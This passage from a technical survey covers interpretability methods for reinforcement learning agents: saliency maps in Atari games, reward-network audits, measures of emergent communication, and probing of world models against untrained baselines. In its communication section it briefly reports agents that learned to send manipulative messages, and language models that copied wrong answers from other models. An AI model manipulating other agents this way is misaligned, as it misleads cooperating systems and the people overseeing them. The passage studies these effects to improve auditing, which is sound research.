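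### Three tests in Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues changed the game state directly using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers set every object's position. They trained agents on two of the games with A2C, a standard algorithm.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can destroy bricks from above. The tunnel often lights up on saliency maps, and a popular interpretation is that agents learn to aim at it. If so, a tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. Researchers tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, and found that saliency on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and grew when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still did not carry over. Saliency therefore depended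 on the tunnel's location as well as its presence. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of "tunnel", but the test measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the heat maps as the player's character. This could mean that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to occur at the same point. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers at similar intervals, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each alteration.

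Reward fell by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early, while saliency on the score stayed close to its original course. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest value accounts for under 8% of the variance. The researchers call all but one of these correlations insignificant in the paper's text, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Part of the correlation may also be artificial, because the researchers set saliency to zero after the agent died, when reward also stopped rising.

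The heat map correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with the score changed the agent's behaviour. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so it could not show what the agent used the score for.

The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to identify and avoid nearby ones. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play. For the fourth of the five enemies, the correlation between distance and object saliency was −0.275, with $p = 8.26 \times 10^{-19}$. The claim predicts a negative correlation, but the p-value is far too small because successive frames are not independent. For the third enemy, the correlation was weaker and in the opposite direction, at 0.119. The researchers then changed the enemies' distances directly. The fourth enemy's correlation shrank to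 −0.028, with $p = 0.75$, and none of the other four showed a clear effect.

If the observations are independent, these two numbers imply about 130 observations and a 95% interval of roughly −0.20 to 0.14 for the correlation. This interval excludes a correlation as strong as the one in ordinary play, but not a weaker one. Most of the original correlation probably came from something other than distance, such as where in the maze the fourth enemy tends to be when it is close.

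The results in the appendix are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that distance and saliency are unrelated. In perturbation maps of ordinary play, all five enemies tended to be brighter when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only the first showed an effect ($r = -0.126$, $p = 0.01$), which is borderline after correcting for five tests. For Jacobian maps, every entry for the intervention is zero, including the p-values. A correlation of zero has a p-value of 1, so these entries look more like a failed calculation than a measured lack of effect.

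### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles return a ball across the screen, and the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames played by a random agent. An agent can therefore earn almost the same reward by following either one.

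Heat maps have supported different accounts of how agents play Pong. The survey by Atrey and colleagues includes a claim that an agent "attends to very little besides its own paddle: not even the ball". The same source also suggests that the agent may have overfitted to its opponent. Delfosse and colleagues' maps of their own agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, which seems consistent with sensible play.

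The researchers found the shortcut with a different kind of agent, built to be readable. It receives the positions of named objects, computes quantities such as the distance between two of them, and picks an action with a decision tree. In the example they examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then hid the opponent while it kept playing. Both the readable agents and the ordinary deep networks fell to about random play. After the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

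Hiding a paddle also creates an unfamiliar picture, which could itself hurt an agent's play. A second test keeps every object on screen but freezes the opponent whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on agents trained with several algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. A DQN agent, which learns Q-values, dropped from 19 to −15, and a PPO agent, whose training adjusts action probabilities directly, dropped from 18 to −15. Human players improved on this version. An agent trained with a third algorithm, IMPALA, scored 9 on the original game and 6 on the altered one, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the shortcut is common but agents don't always learn it.

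The heat maps correctly showed which objects affected the agents' output, including the opponent. People assumed that the agents used the ball to decide where to go and the opponent for tactics, and nothing in the maps could have shown that this was mistaken. The freezing test shows that the agents could not play well using the ball alone, though it does not show that they ignored the ball altogether.

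### Agents in altered games

The Pong test is one of more than 200 in HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games that Blüml and colleagues made by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most of the changes should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They tested agents on about 30 of these changes across 17 games. They also had about 130 people practise one game each, then play the original and an altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games compared. IMPALA agents lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15, and agents trained with the other algorithms did worse.

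In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 when the cars stood still, while the IMPALA agent's rose from 33 to 35. In Boxing, the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when the player's character was turned red.

A lower score shows that an agent relied on something the change removed or disturbed, but not what it was. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb to her captive joey. The PPO agent scored 13,525 in the original game and zero once the researchers had removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents in this game tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more than rescuing the joey. Such an agent has no way to score without monkeys, so the zero does not show that it was unable to cope with an unfamiliar scene.

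More recent tests have mostly confirmed the pattern. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules and make changes that HackAtari cannot, such as moving Kangaroo's ladders. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, with three seeds each, and tested them on altered versions, where scores mostly fell and rarely rose.

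The form of the input also affects how fragile an agent is. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents lists of objects instead of pictures. Agents lost 30% of their score on HackAtari when positions were measured from a corner of the screen, while the same kind of network lost 4% when positions were measured from the player's character. Two such agents could depend on exactly the same objects, and an object map would then not show that one was much more fragile.

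### Maps of networks with randomised weights

All of this assumes that a map reflects the network it came from. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to check this, similar to using an untrained network as a control for probes. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the map each time. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Some popular methods failed, apparently because they mostly traced features of the picture, such as edges.

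Huber and colleagues applied the check to DQN agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 frames from each game and five ways of making perturbation maps. Most of the methods passed, with the exception of the blurring method whose formula appears above. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black discs made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, largely fixed the problem. The original method probably failed because, as in the example with three logits, it counts a shift in every output as saliency even if the shift doesn't affect the choice.

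A map can depend on the weights, and so pass this check, but still rank the pixels badly. Huber and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They covered the whole frame, uncovered the pixels the map ranked as most important, 84 at a time, and measured how quickly the network's output for its original action recovered. The output should recover sooner with a good map than with a map of random values.

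The results depended on how the researchers set up the test. In one version they covered the frame with random noise and measured the chosen action's advantage, meaning how much better the network rated it than the state as a whole. For Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method in the main comparison, though by tiny margins. Two methods overtook the random maps once the researchers changed the colour or noise used to make the maps, but both then did about as badly as random maps in tests that covered the frame in black. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, similarly warns that such tests are sensitive to the size of the altered regions and to what replaces them. An auditor can easily choose a version of the test that favours a preferred map without meaning to.

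### Heat maps of learned reward functions

Some designers cannot write down the reward they want, so they train a second network to predict it from examples of human behaviour or judgement. Auditing that network could reveal a bad objective before any agent learns to pursue it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell tried using saliency maps for such an audit in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They trained their reward networks on the true rewards, which should be easier than learning from people.

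Their simplest environment was a small grid with one goal square, in either the top left or the bottom right corner. An agent earned 1 point for moving onto the goal, which it then covered. The reward network received pictures of the grid before and after each move. It needs both to calculate the reward correctly, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has reached it. But the gradient map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second picture.

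The map narrowed down the possible explanations, and the researchers guessed that the network predicted a reward whenever no goal was visible. They confirmed this with artificial pictures. When they deleted the goal, the network predicted a reward of about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it predicted about 0 instead of 1. With many goals, the prediction was strongly negative.

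In a new grid with goals in both corners, the faulty reward's predictions were far from the true values, yet agents trained on it performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The faulty reward gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for standing elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the better option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly in an environment where some object removed all the goals, because agents would learn to seek out that object.

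A similar gap appeared in Seaquest. The most salient region for the reward network was the score display, which updates at the moment the points arrive. In Breakout, where the display updates one step later, the ball was most salient. Removing the display made the reward predictions much noisier in Seaquest but left them unchanged in Breakout, as the maps had suggested. Agents could still learn Seaquest from the noisy predictions, scoring 540 without the display and 712 with it. The maps correctly indicated when the network's output would change, but not whether the change would matter to an agent trained on it.

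### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for finding hypotheses that experiments can then test. The reward study used them this way, and later work has made finding hypotheses less subjective.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency inside each object and average it over a fixed set of frames, so that they can compare agents numerically rather than by eye. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. Bricks ended up with about 60% of the total saliency in agents trained with DQN and a variant of it, and about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks hurt the first group more, as expected if the totals reflect what the agents rely on. Scores in that group fell almost to zero at times during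 training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as usual. Recolouring the wall and the score display, which had little saliency, affected none of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

This is good evidence that the totals carried information about the agents, but it is weaker than 40 independent confirmations would be. The agents fall into two groups that differ in learning algorithm as well as saliency, so another difference between the algorithms could explain the result. The finding also does not hold for every DQN agent. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN agent's score rose from 123 to 144. Atari agents usually receive greyscale images, so the effect of a new colour may depend mainly on its brightness.

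Testing the network itself is more direct. In 2020, researchers studying a CoinRun agent traced its value estimates back to a hidden layer and found combinations of units that seemed to detect particular objects. One combination appeared to respond to buzzsaws, which kill the character, and another to enemies moving left. The researchers then edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to one or the other, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

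| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. If the researchers had misread the units, the edits would probably have done nothing or made the agent worse at everything. Enemies can turn round, which explains the increase for enemies moving right. In the last row, making the buzzsaws invisible caused far more deaths than the edit did, so the network must have had other ways to detect them that the researchers missed.

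The method worked less well on agents that had trained on fewer levels. Two researchers judged whether each combination of units had a sensible meaning, and on average accepted about 84% in agents trained on 100,000 levels and 20% in agents trained on 100. Their judgements were subjective and not fully blind, and they called the link between varied training and readable units highly unproven. If the link is real, Atari agents are hard to audit this way, because most Atari games repeat the same few screens.

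## Messages between agents that carry information but change nothing

Researchers sometimes train several agents together and let them send each other symbols that have no meaning when training starts. If the agents learn to coordinate through these symbols, researchers call the result emergent communication. They want to understand it, partly so that people can monitor what the agents are doing. But an agent's messages can predict its next move while having little effect on the other agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose messages predicted their moves, but the agents that received those messages hardly ever acted on them. An auditor who checks only whether an agent's messages predict its moves may wrongly conclude that it is announcing its plans to the others.

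### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues set two requirements for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour. The distinction resembles the one between information that can be decoded from a single network and information that the network uses. Most agents with a communication channel meet both definitions to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how strongly an agent signals or listens.

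Most of the measures that Lowe and colleagues found in the literature concerned signalling. One of them, speaker consistency, comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the version that Lowe and colleagues used, it is the mutual information between the message $m$ that an agent sends and the action $a$ that it then takes:

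$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)},$$

where $p(a,m)$ is the share of rounds in which the message and the action occur together. The score is 0 if the message gives no information about the action. If an agent takes two actions equally often and its message always reveals which one is coming, the score is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Nothing in the formula refers to the receiver.

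### Matrix games with a message channel

In the experiments, two agents with partly overlapping interests played games in which each agent had a table giving its reward for every combination of their actions. Both agents saw both tables. One agent, picked at random, sent a symbol, and the other saw it and replied with a symbol. Then both acted at the same time. There was no penalty for sending messages, and the agents had no record of earlier rounds. The tables had 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8 entries, and the agents had 4, 6 or 10 symbols to choose from.

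Each agent was a small network whose shared layers fed separate outputs for the action and the message. Lowe and colleagues trained both outputs with REINFORCE, using the reward from the round.

When the payoff tables stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to signal. In games with some common interest, each agent settled on one action, so they had nothing to signal. The researchers then drew new random tables for every round, which made the other agent harder to predict. Speaker consistency rose to 0.19, 0.48 and 0.54 for the three table sizes, compared with at most 0.02 for random messages. Plots of one pair's choices also showed an agent clearly signalling its next action.

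As a negative control, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The agents' messages could then have no effect, so speaker consistency should have disappeared if it arose because the messages were useful. The table shows the scores for this and two other variants.

| Training condition | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
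| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference to the scores or the rewards. Agents in the 2×2 games earned 1.43 per round with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones, and the differences in the larger games were also within the margin of error.

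### How messages come to match actions

The correlation comes from the layers that the action and message outputs share. The action output is linear, so it can choose well only if the last shared layer maps rounds that call for different actions to different regions of its activation space. Lowe and colleagues plotted that layer's activations for 100 games and found this separation. The message output is also linear and receives the same activations, so almost any weights, even random ones, will favour different messages in different regions.

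In a simplified example, one shared unit outputs +1 when the agent is about to go left and −1 when it is about to go right. Suppose the message output has random weights of 0.8 for symbol X and −0.3 for symbol Y. Before a move left, the logits are 0.8 and −0.3, and the softmax gives X a probability of 0.75. Before a move right, the logits are −0.8 and 0.3, and the probability of X is 0.25. If the agent goes left and right equally often, its speaker consistency is 0.13, even though the message weights were never trained.

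The last row of the table supports this explanation, because using separate networks removed most of the correlation. The 4×4 score of 0.124 is still well above the 0.008 that random messages gave, although Lowe and colleagues say the correlation disappeared. Both networks received the same payoff tables, so some dependence between messages and actions could remain without shared layers.

The messages contained information about the sender's next action, but the receivers did not use it. The researchers trained probes to predict an agent's action from its opponent's inputs, with and without the message. Leaving out the message hardly reduced accuracy. The receiver could already see both payoff tables, and the message added little to that information.

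The pattern also held with a different training algorithm, A2C, and agents that remembered the previous five rounds. Lowe and colleagues suspect it can occur wherever actions and messages share layers, a common design, but they do not claim that it occurs often.

### Switching the message

To measure listening, an auditor has to intervene on the message. The causal influence of communication (CIC) does this one round at a time. The auditor holds everything else that the receiver observes, $o$, fixed, feeds in each possible message in turn, and records the receiver's action probabilities $\pi(a \mid o,m)$. For that round,

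$$\mathrm{CIC}(o) = \sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a \mid o,m)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid o,m)}{\bar\pi(a \mid o)},$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender sends $m$ in this round, and $\bar\pi(a \mid o)$ is the receiver's action probability averaged over messages with those weights. The final score is the average over many rounds.

Suppose the sender uses messages X and Y equally often. The receiver goes left with probability 0.9 after X, and this probability drops to 0.1 when the auditor switches the message to Y. The average probability of going left is 0.5, so each message has a value of $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. The causal influence of communication (CIC) is the average of these values, which is also 0.37. If the receiver goes left with probability 0.9 after either message, the CIC is 0, no matter how well the messages predict the sender's own moves.

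An earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, requires no intervention. It is the mutual information between one agent's messages and the other's actions across all rounds. Lowe and colleagues point out that it can miss cases where the receiver does respond to messages. In the example, suppose the payoffs reverse the best reply in half of the rounds, so that after X the receiver mostly goes left in one half and right in the other. Across all rounds it goes left half the time after either message, so the measure is 0. The CIC is still 0.37, because it compares messages within a round. Instantaneous coordination can also be positive when neither agent influences the other, if both respond to the same event.

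Lowe and colleagues computed the causal influence of communication (CIC) for 1,000 test games. It averaged 1.408 for 2×2 tables, 1.797 for 4×4 and 2.303 for 8×8. The paper gives 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 as the values when the message has no effect, although the formula should give zero in that case. These values equal $\ln 4$, $\ln 6$ and $\ln 10$, the logarithms of the numbers of symbols, so the calculation probably added a constant. Subtracting it leaves about 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000, which means the agents barely listened to the messages. A reader who compared 1.408 with zero would wrongly conclude that the agents listened strongly.

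The score was within 2% of its floor in 89.3% of the 2×2 games, 97.9% of the 4×4 games and 99.9% of the 8×8 games. The message therefore had a measurable effect in about one in ten 2×2 games. Even if those games account for all of the excess over the floor, the average influence of messages in them was only about 0.2. The claim that messages changed nothing is slightly exaggerated for the 2×2 games, though it is accurate for the 8×8 games.

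### What causal influence misses

An average over rounds can hide influence that occurs in only a few of them. A CIC of 0.37 in 1% of rounds and zero in the rest averages 0.004. Jaques and colleagues found such occasional influence in two games where several agents gather apples, after training the agents' message outputs with a reward for influencing others. An agent's influence exceeded its mean in less than 10% of time steps. Messages and the receivers' next actions were strongly related in those steps, but not over the whole run. Auditors should therefore check the distribution of scores as well as the mean.

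Weighting by $p(m)$ has a similar effect. If the sender in the example sends X 99% of the time, the CIC falls from 0.37 to 0.017, although the receiver still reverses its behaviour whenever Y arrives. If Y is an alarm, this rare response may be the whole purpose of the channel.

The version above also measures a message's effect only on the receiver's next action. An agent with a recurrent state could store a message and act on it twenty steps later, and a message made of several symbols may have no effect until the last one arrives. High one-step influence is therefore not necessary for positive listening, although the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and following the other agents' behaviour for longer. As Jaques and colleagues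 explain, the auditor also has to hold the receiver's recurrent state fixed, or earlier events could affect both the message and the action.

A message can score high without helping the receiver. Jaques and colleagues argue that high-scoring messages usually should help, because they trained the receiver's actions only on rewards from the game, leaving it free to ignore useless messages. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. But better training might explain both. The researchers add that the result may depend on repeated contact, since a sender that misleads others would lose its influence over time.

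Other work has found that messages can influence agents in harmful ways. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), self-interested agents that shared a channel with cooperative ones learned to send manipulative messages, although their designers had programmed them only to disregard the others' rewards. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested language models that receive another model's conclusion before answering. When a receiver would have answered correctly by itself, a wrong message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases the researchers audited, the receiver had copied the specific wrong answer.

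Measures also lose their value as evidence once designers train on them. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a term to the training objective that pushes agents towards positive signalling. If an auditor later finds that such an agent signals, this mainly shows that the training worked.

### Later tests with swapped messages

To test whether communication is useful, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it, then comparing their rewards. They advise against cutting the channel after training to see whether the reward falls, because networks can fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. Swapping in a real message from a different situation takes less computation than training a second set of agents, and the substitute at least resembles messages the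 receiver saw in training.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) applied this test to a game with a sender and a receiver. In the first version, one fixed pair of actions was best whatever the sender saw, so the channel carried nothing. Liu redesigned the game so that only the sender saw a label and the receiver had to identify it from the message. The receiver still scored at chance (0.500), and changing the message had no detectable effect. This was a false negative about what the agents could learn, because the run had made only 79 updates to the networks. After 12,500 updates, the receiver's accuracy was 0.999 with the true message, 0.503 with a shuffled one and 0.500 with none.

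Two of Liu's other analyses had given impressive but meaningless results. One estimated the mutual information between whole messages and the label, and reached the maximum of 1 bit. There were so many possible messages that most appeared rarely, and a message that appears only once seems to identify its label perfectly, even if it is random. Liu replaced this with a separate estimate for each position in the message, compared with the result for shuffled data. The other analysis checked which symbol went with which action, but the match was guaranteed because the code chose the action by reading the first symbol directly.

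The successful result comes from a single game designed so that the receiver needed the message to succeed. In the matrix games, the receiver already had the information it needed. Together, the two studies suggest that an auditor should first check what information the receiver lacks without the message.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied the ideas of signalling, listening and causal influence to language models that pass each other internal activations instead of text. They compared accuracy with the real message, with a message from another problem, and with no message. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, adding the channel changed the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by −1.00 percentage points. That looks like a channel with no effect, but it combines two opposite ones:

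$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17.$$

A message from the wrong problem lowered the model's score by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the right one raised the score by 5.17. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the channel raised the same model's score by 15.00 points, and by 8.33 when the message came from another problem. So more than half of the gain did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem being solved. The tests used only 100 and 60 problems, so the exact share is uncertain.

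Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K this did about as well as the other agent's message, so a message's content can be useful even when it doesn't need to come from a second agent. To check their harness, they replaced a message with itself, which should have no effect, and blocked the message entirely, which should remove any difference between real and swapped messages.

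Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, examined another common argument for the value of messages. Researchers often compute how many more questions a system would get right if an oracle could pick the best answer from several versions, such as the receiver alone and the receiver with a message. Anything that changes answers will produce a gain, because the oracle keeps every lucky change and discards the rest. A large gain therefore doesn't by itself show that the messages contain something the receiver lacks. Li, Yang and colleagues tried two inputs with no information about the answer: the same question with its options reordered, and a message written for another question. After they matched the number of changed answers, these inputs reproduced a median of 76% of the oracle's gain over the receiver alone. Text messages generally added more correct answers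 than this baseline, so their content probably helped.

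## Game state decoded from learned world models and from untrained networks

A probe can recover information that training never put into a network, which makes a high probe score hard to interpret. Recent work on world models, the networks that some agents train to predict how the environment will respond to their actions, is an example. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, to find out whether they represent the state of the Atari games they predict.

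IRIS compresses each 64×64 frame into 16 tokens, and a transformer with ten layers predicts the tokens that come next. DIAMOND produces the next frame by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Its network narrows to a bottleneck in the middle. Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, took the true positions and scores from the console's memory, and trained linear probes to predict them. The measure of success was

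$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value in frame $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A probe can score below 0 on frames it was not fitted to. The table gives the results for Breakout.

| Input to the linear probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
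|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

### What the baselines establish

Linear probes decode the paddle and the score display almost perfectly from the world models, but they do just as well on the raw pixels, so these results are not evidence about the world models. The ball seems to provide better evidence, since probes score 0.85 on the world models and −1.31 on the pixels.

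A probe that finds nothing useful should learn to predict the average and score about 0. A score of −1.21 means that the probe's squared error was 2.21 times that of predicting the average. The probe had probably fitted chance patterns in its training frames. A colour frame of this size contains 12,288 numbers, and Zhang's five-fold cross-validation left about 8,000 frames for fitting, so the raw-pixel probe had more weights than examples. A heavier penalty on large weights would probably have raised the failed baselines' scores to 0 or higher.

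A negative probe score does not mean the information is missing. In DIAMOND, probes on the early stages scored as low as −1.45 for the ball's position, yet probes on the bottleneck, which receives the frame through those stages, reached 0.81. The random model's −1.14 for the paddle is therefore weak evidence that a random network loses the paddle's position.

In Pong, linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND, but Zhang tabulates baselines only for Breakout. Baselines matter more in Pong because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball. If the correlation is the same in Zhang's frames, the paddle's height alone would predict the ball's height with an $R^2$ of $0.996^2 \approx 0.99$.

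Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses what the probes found, by pushing the activations in a middle layer along each probe's direction. The predicted tokens changed more as the push got harder, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations, but a harder push in almost any direction would change the predictions more. A better test would compare the probe's direction with random directions of the same length, and check whether the ball in the predicted frame moves the way the probe implies. The effect was also small. At the strongest push reported, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle, compared with more than 1 for replacing the most important of the 16 tokens.

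Most of the information the probes found was present before IRIS made any prediction. Probes scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position on the part that compresses the frames and 0.85 on the transformer. Zhang suggests that the transformer adds information about how the game changes over time, which probes on single frames cannot measure.

### Positions survive random filters

An untrained network can preserve a lot of game state. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) labelled the console memory of 22 games and trained linear classifiers to read those labels from several kinds of network. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false positives. A convolutional network with random weights averaged 0.44, compared with 0.40 for a network trained to compress and reconstruct the frames and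 0.14 for always guessing the most common value.

The reason is that a convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole picture, so when an object moves, the response to it moves too. Take a strip of pixels that is black except for one white pixel at position $k$, and a filter that happens to produce 0.3, −0.7 and 0.5 around that pixel. The network sets negative values to zero, which leaves 0.3 at position $k-1$ and 0.5 at $k+1$. A linear probe can multiply each output by its position and add the results:

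$$0.3(k-1) + 0.5(k+1) = 0.8k + 0.2.$$

Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 gives $k$ exactly, although nobody trained the filter.

Real frames are more crowded, and a random network easily loses small objects. For balls and missiles, it scored 0.19, barely above the 0.14 from guessing. It did much better on scores, clocks and lives (0.58) and on large objects such as enemies (0.50). It averaged 0.51 in Breakout but only 0.17 in Pong. So an auditor has to run a random network to find out whether it retains the ball.

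The same problem affects trained policies. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a policy that builds molecules step by step. Linear probes recovered chemical properties from its activations, but for every property, the score on an untrained copy of the network was within 0.036 of the score on the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. The researchers concluded that the scores reflected the architecture and the input, not chemical knowledge the policy had learned.

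Linear probes can decode more from wider untrained networks, because these contain more random combinations of the input. In a toy problem with two hidden quantities, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found that a probe could decode the quantities as well from a random network with 1,024 hidden units as from a trained one. Running the regression backwards, from the hidden quantities to the activations, distinguished the two networks. The quantities explained nearly all the variation in the trained network's activations but only about 20% in the random network's.

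### What the probe learns by itself

A probe is also a trained model, and a flexible one can learn the task with little information from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language network. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so the probe had to memorise the pairs. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

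| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may simply make each word easier to identify.

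Zhang also reports a "selectivity gap", but defines it as the $R^2$ of a nonlinear probe minus that of a linear one. This measures how linear the encoding is, and can't show whether a probe has memorised its task. Shuffling the labels frame by frame doesn't measure memorisation either, because the test frames get new random labels that the probe couldn't have learned. A control task needs to assign random labels to something that recurs in both the training and test frames. In Breakout, an auditor could divide the paddle's range into 20 zones, give each zone a random number, and test whether the probe learns these numbers as easily as the paddle's true position.

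Researchers have objected to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to one is a lookup table, so the task may be too unlike real language for a fair comparison. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity contradicted another of its measures, and questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart also helps with the control task.

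An auditor can also vary the size of the probe. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does this for robot policies that take images and instructions as input. The researchers trained wider and wider probes to predict how much of a task remained, and checked whether the extra width helped more with the true labels than with shuffled ones.

### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025, turns the comparison with untrained networks into a formal test. The revised version calls the correlations with film reviews in a randomised BERT the easy case, because correcting for multiple tests removes them. But a probe on the same network still predicted sentiment better than chance, and testing that result requires a different null hypothesis.

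The auditor computes a score $T$ for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{B+1}.$$

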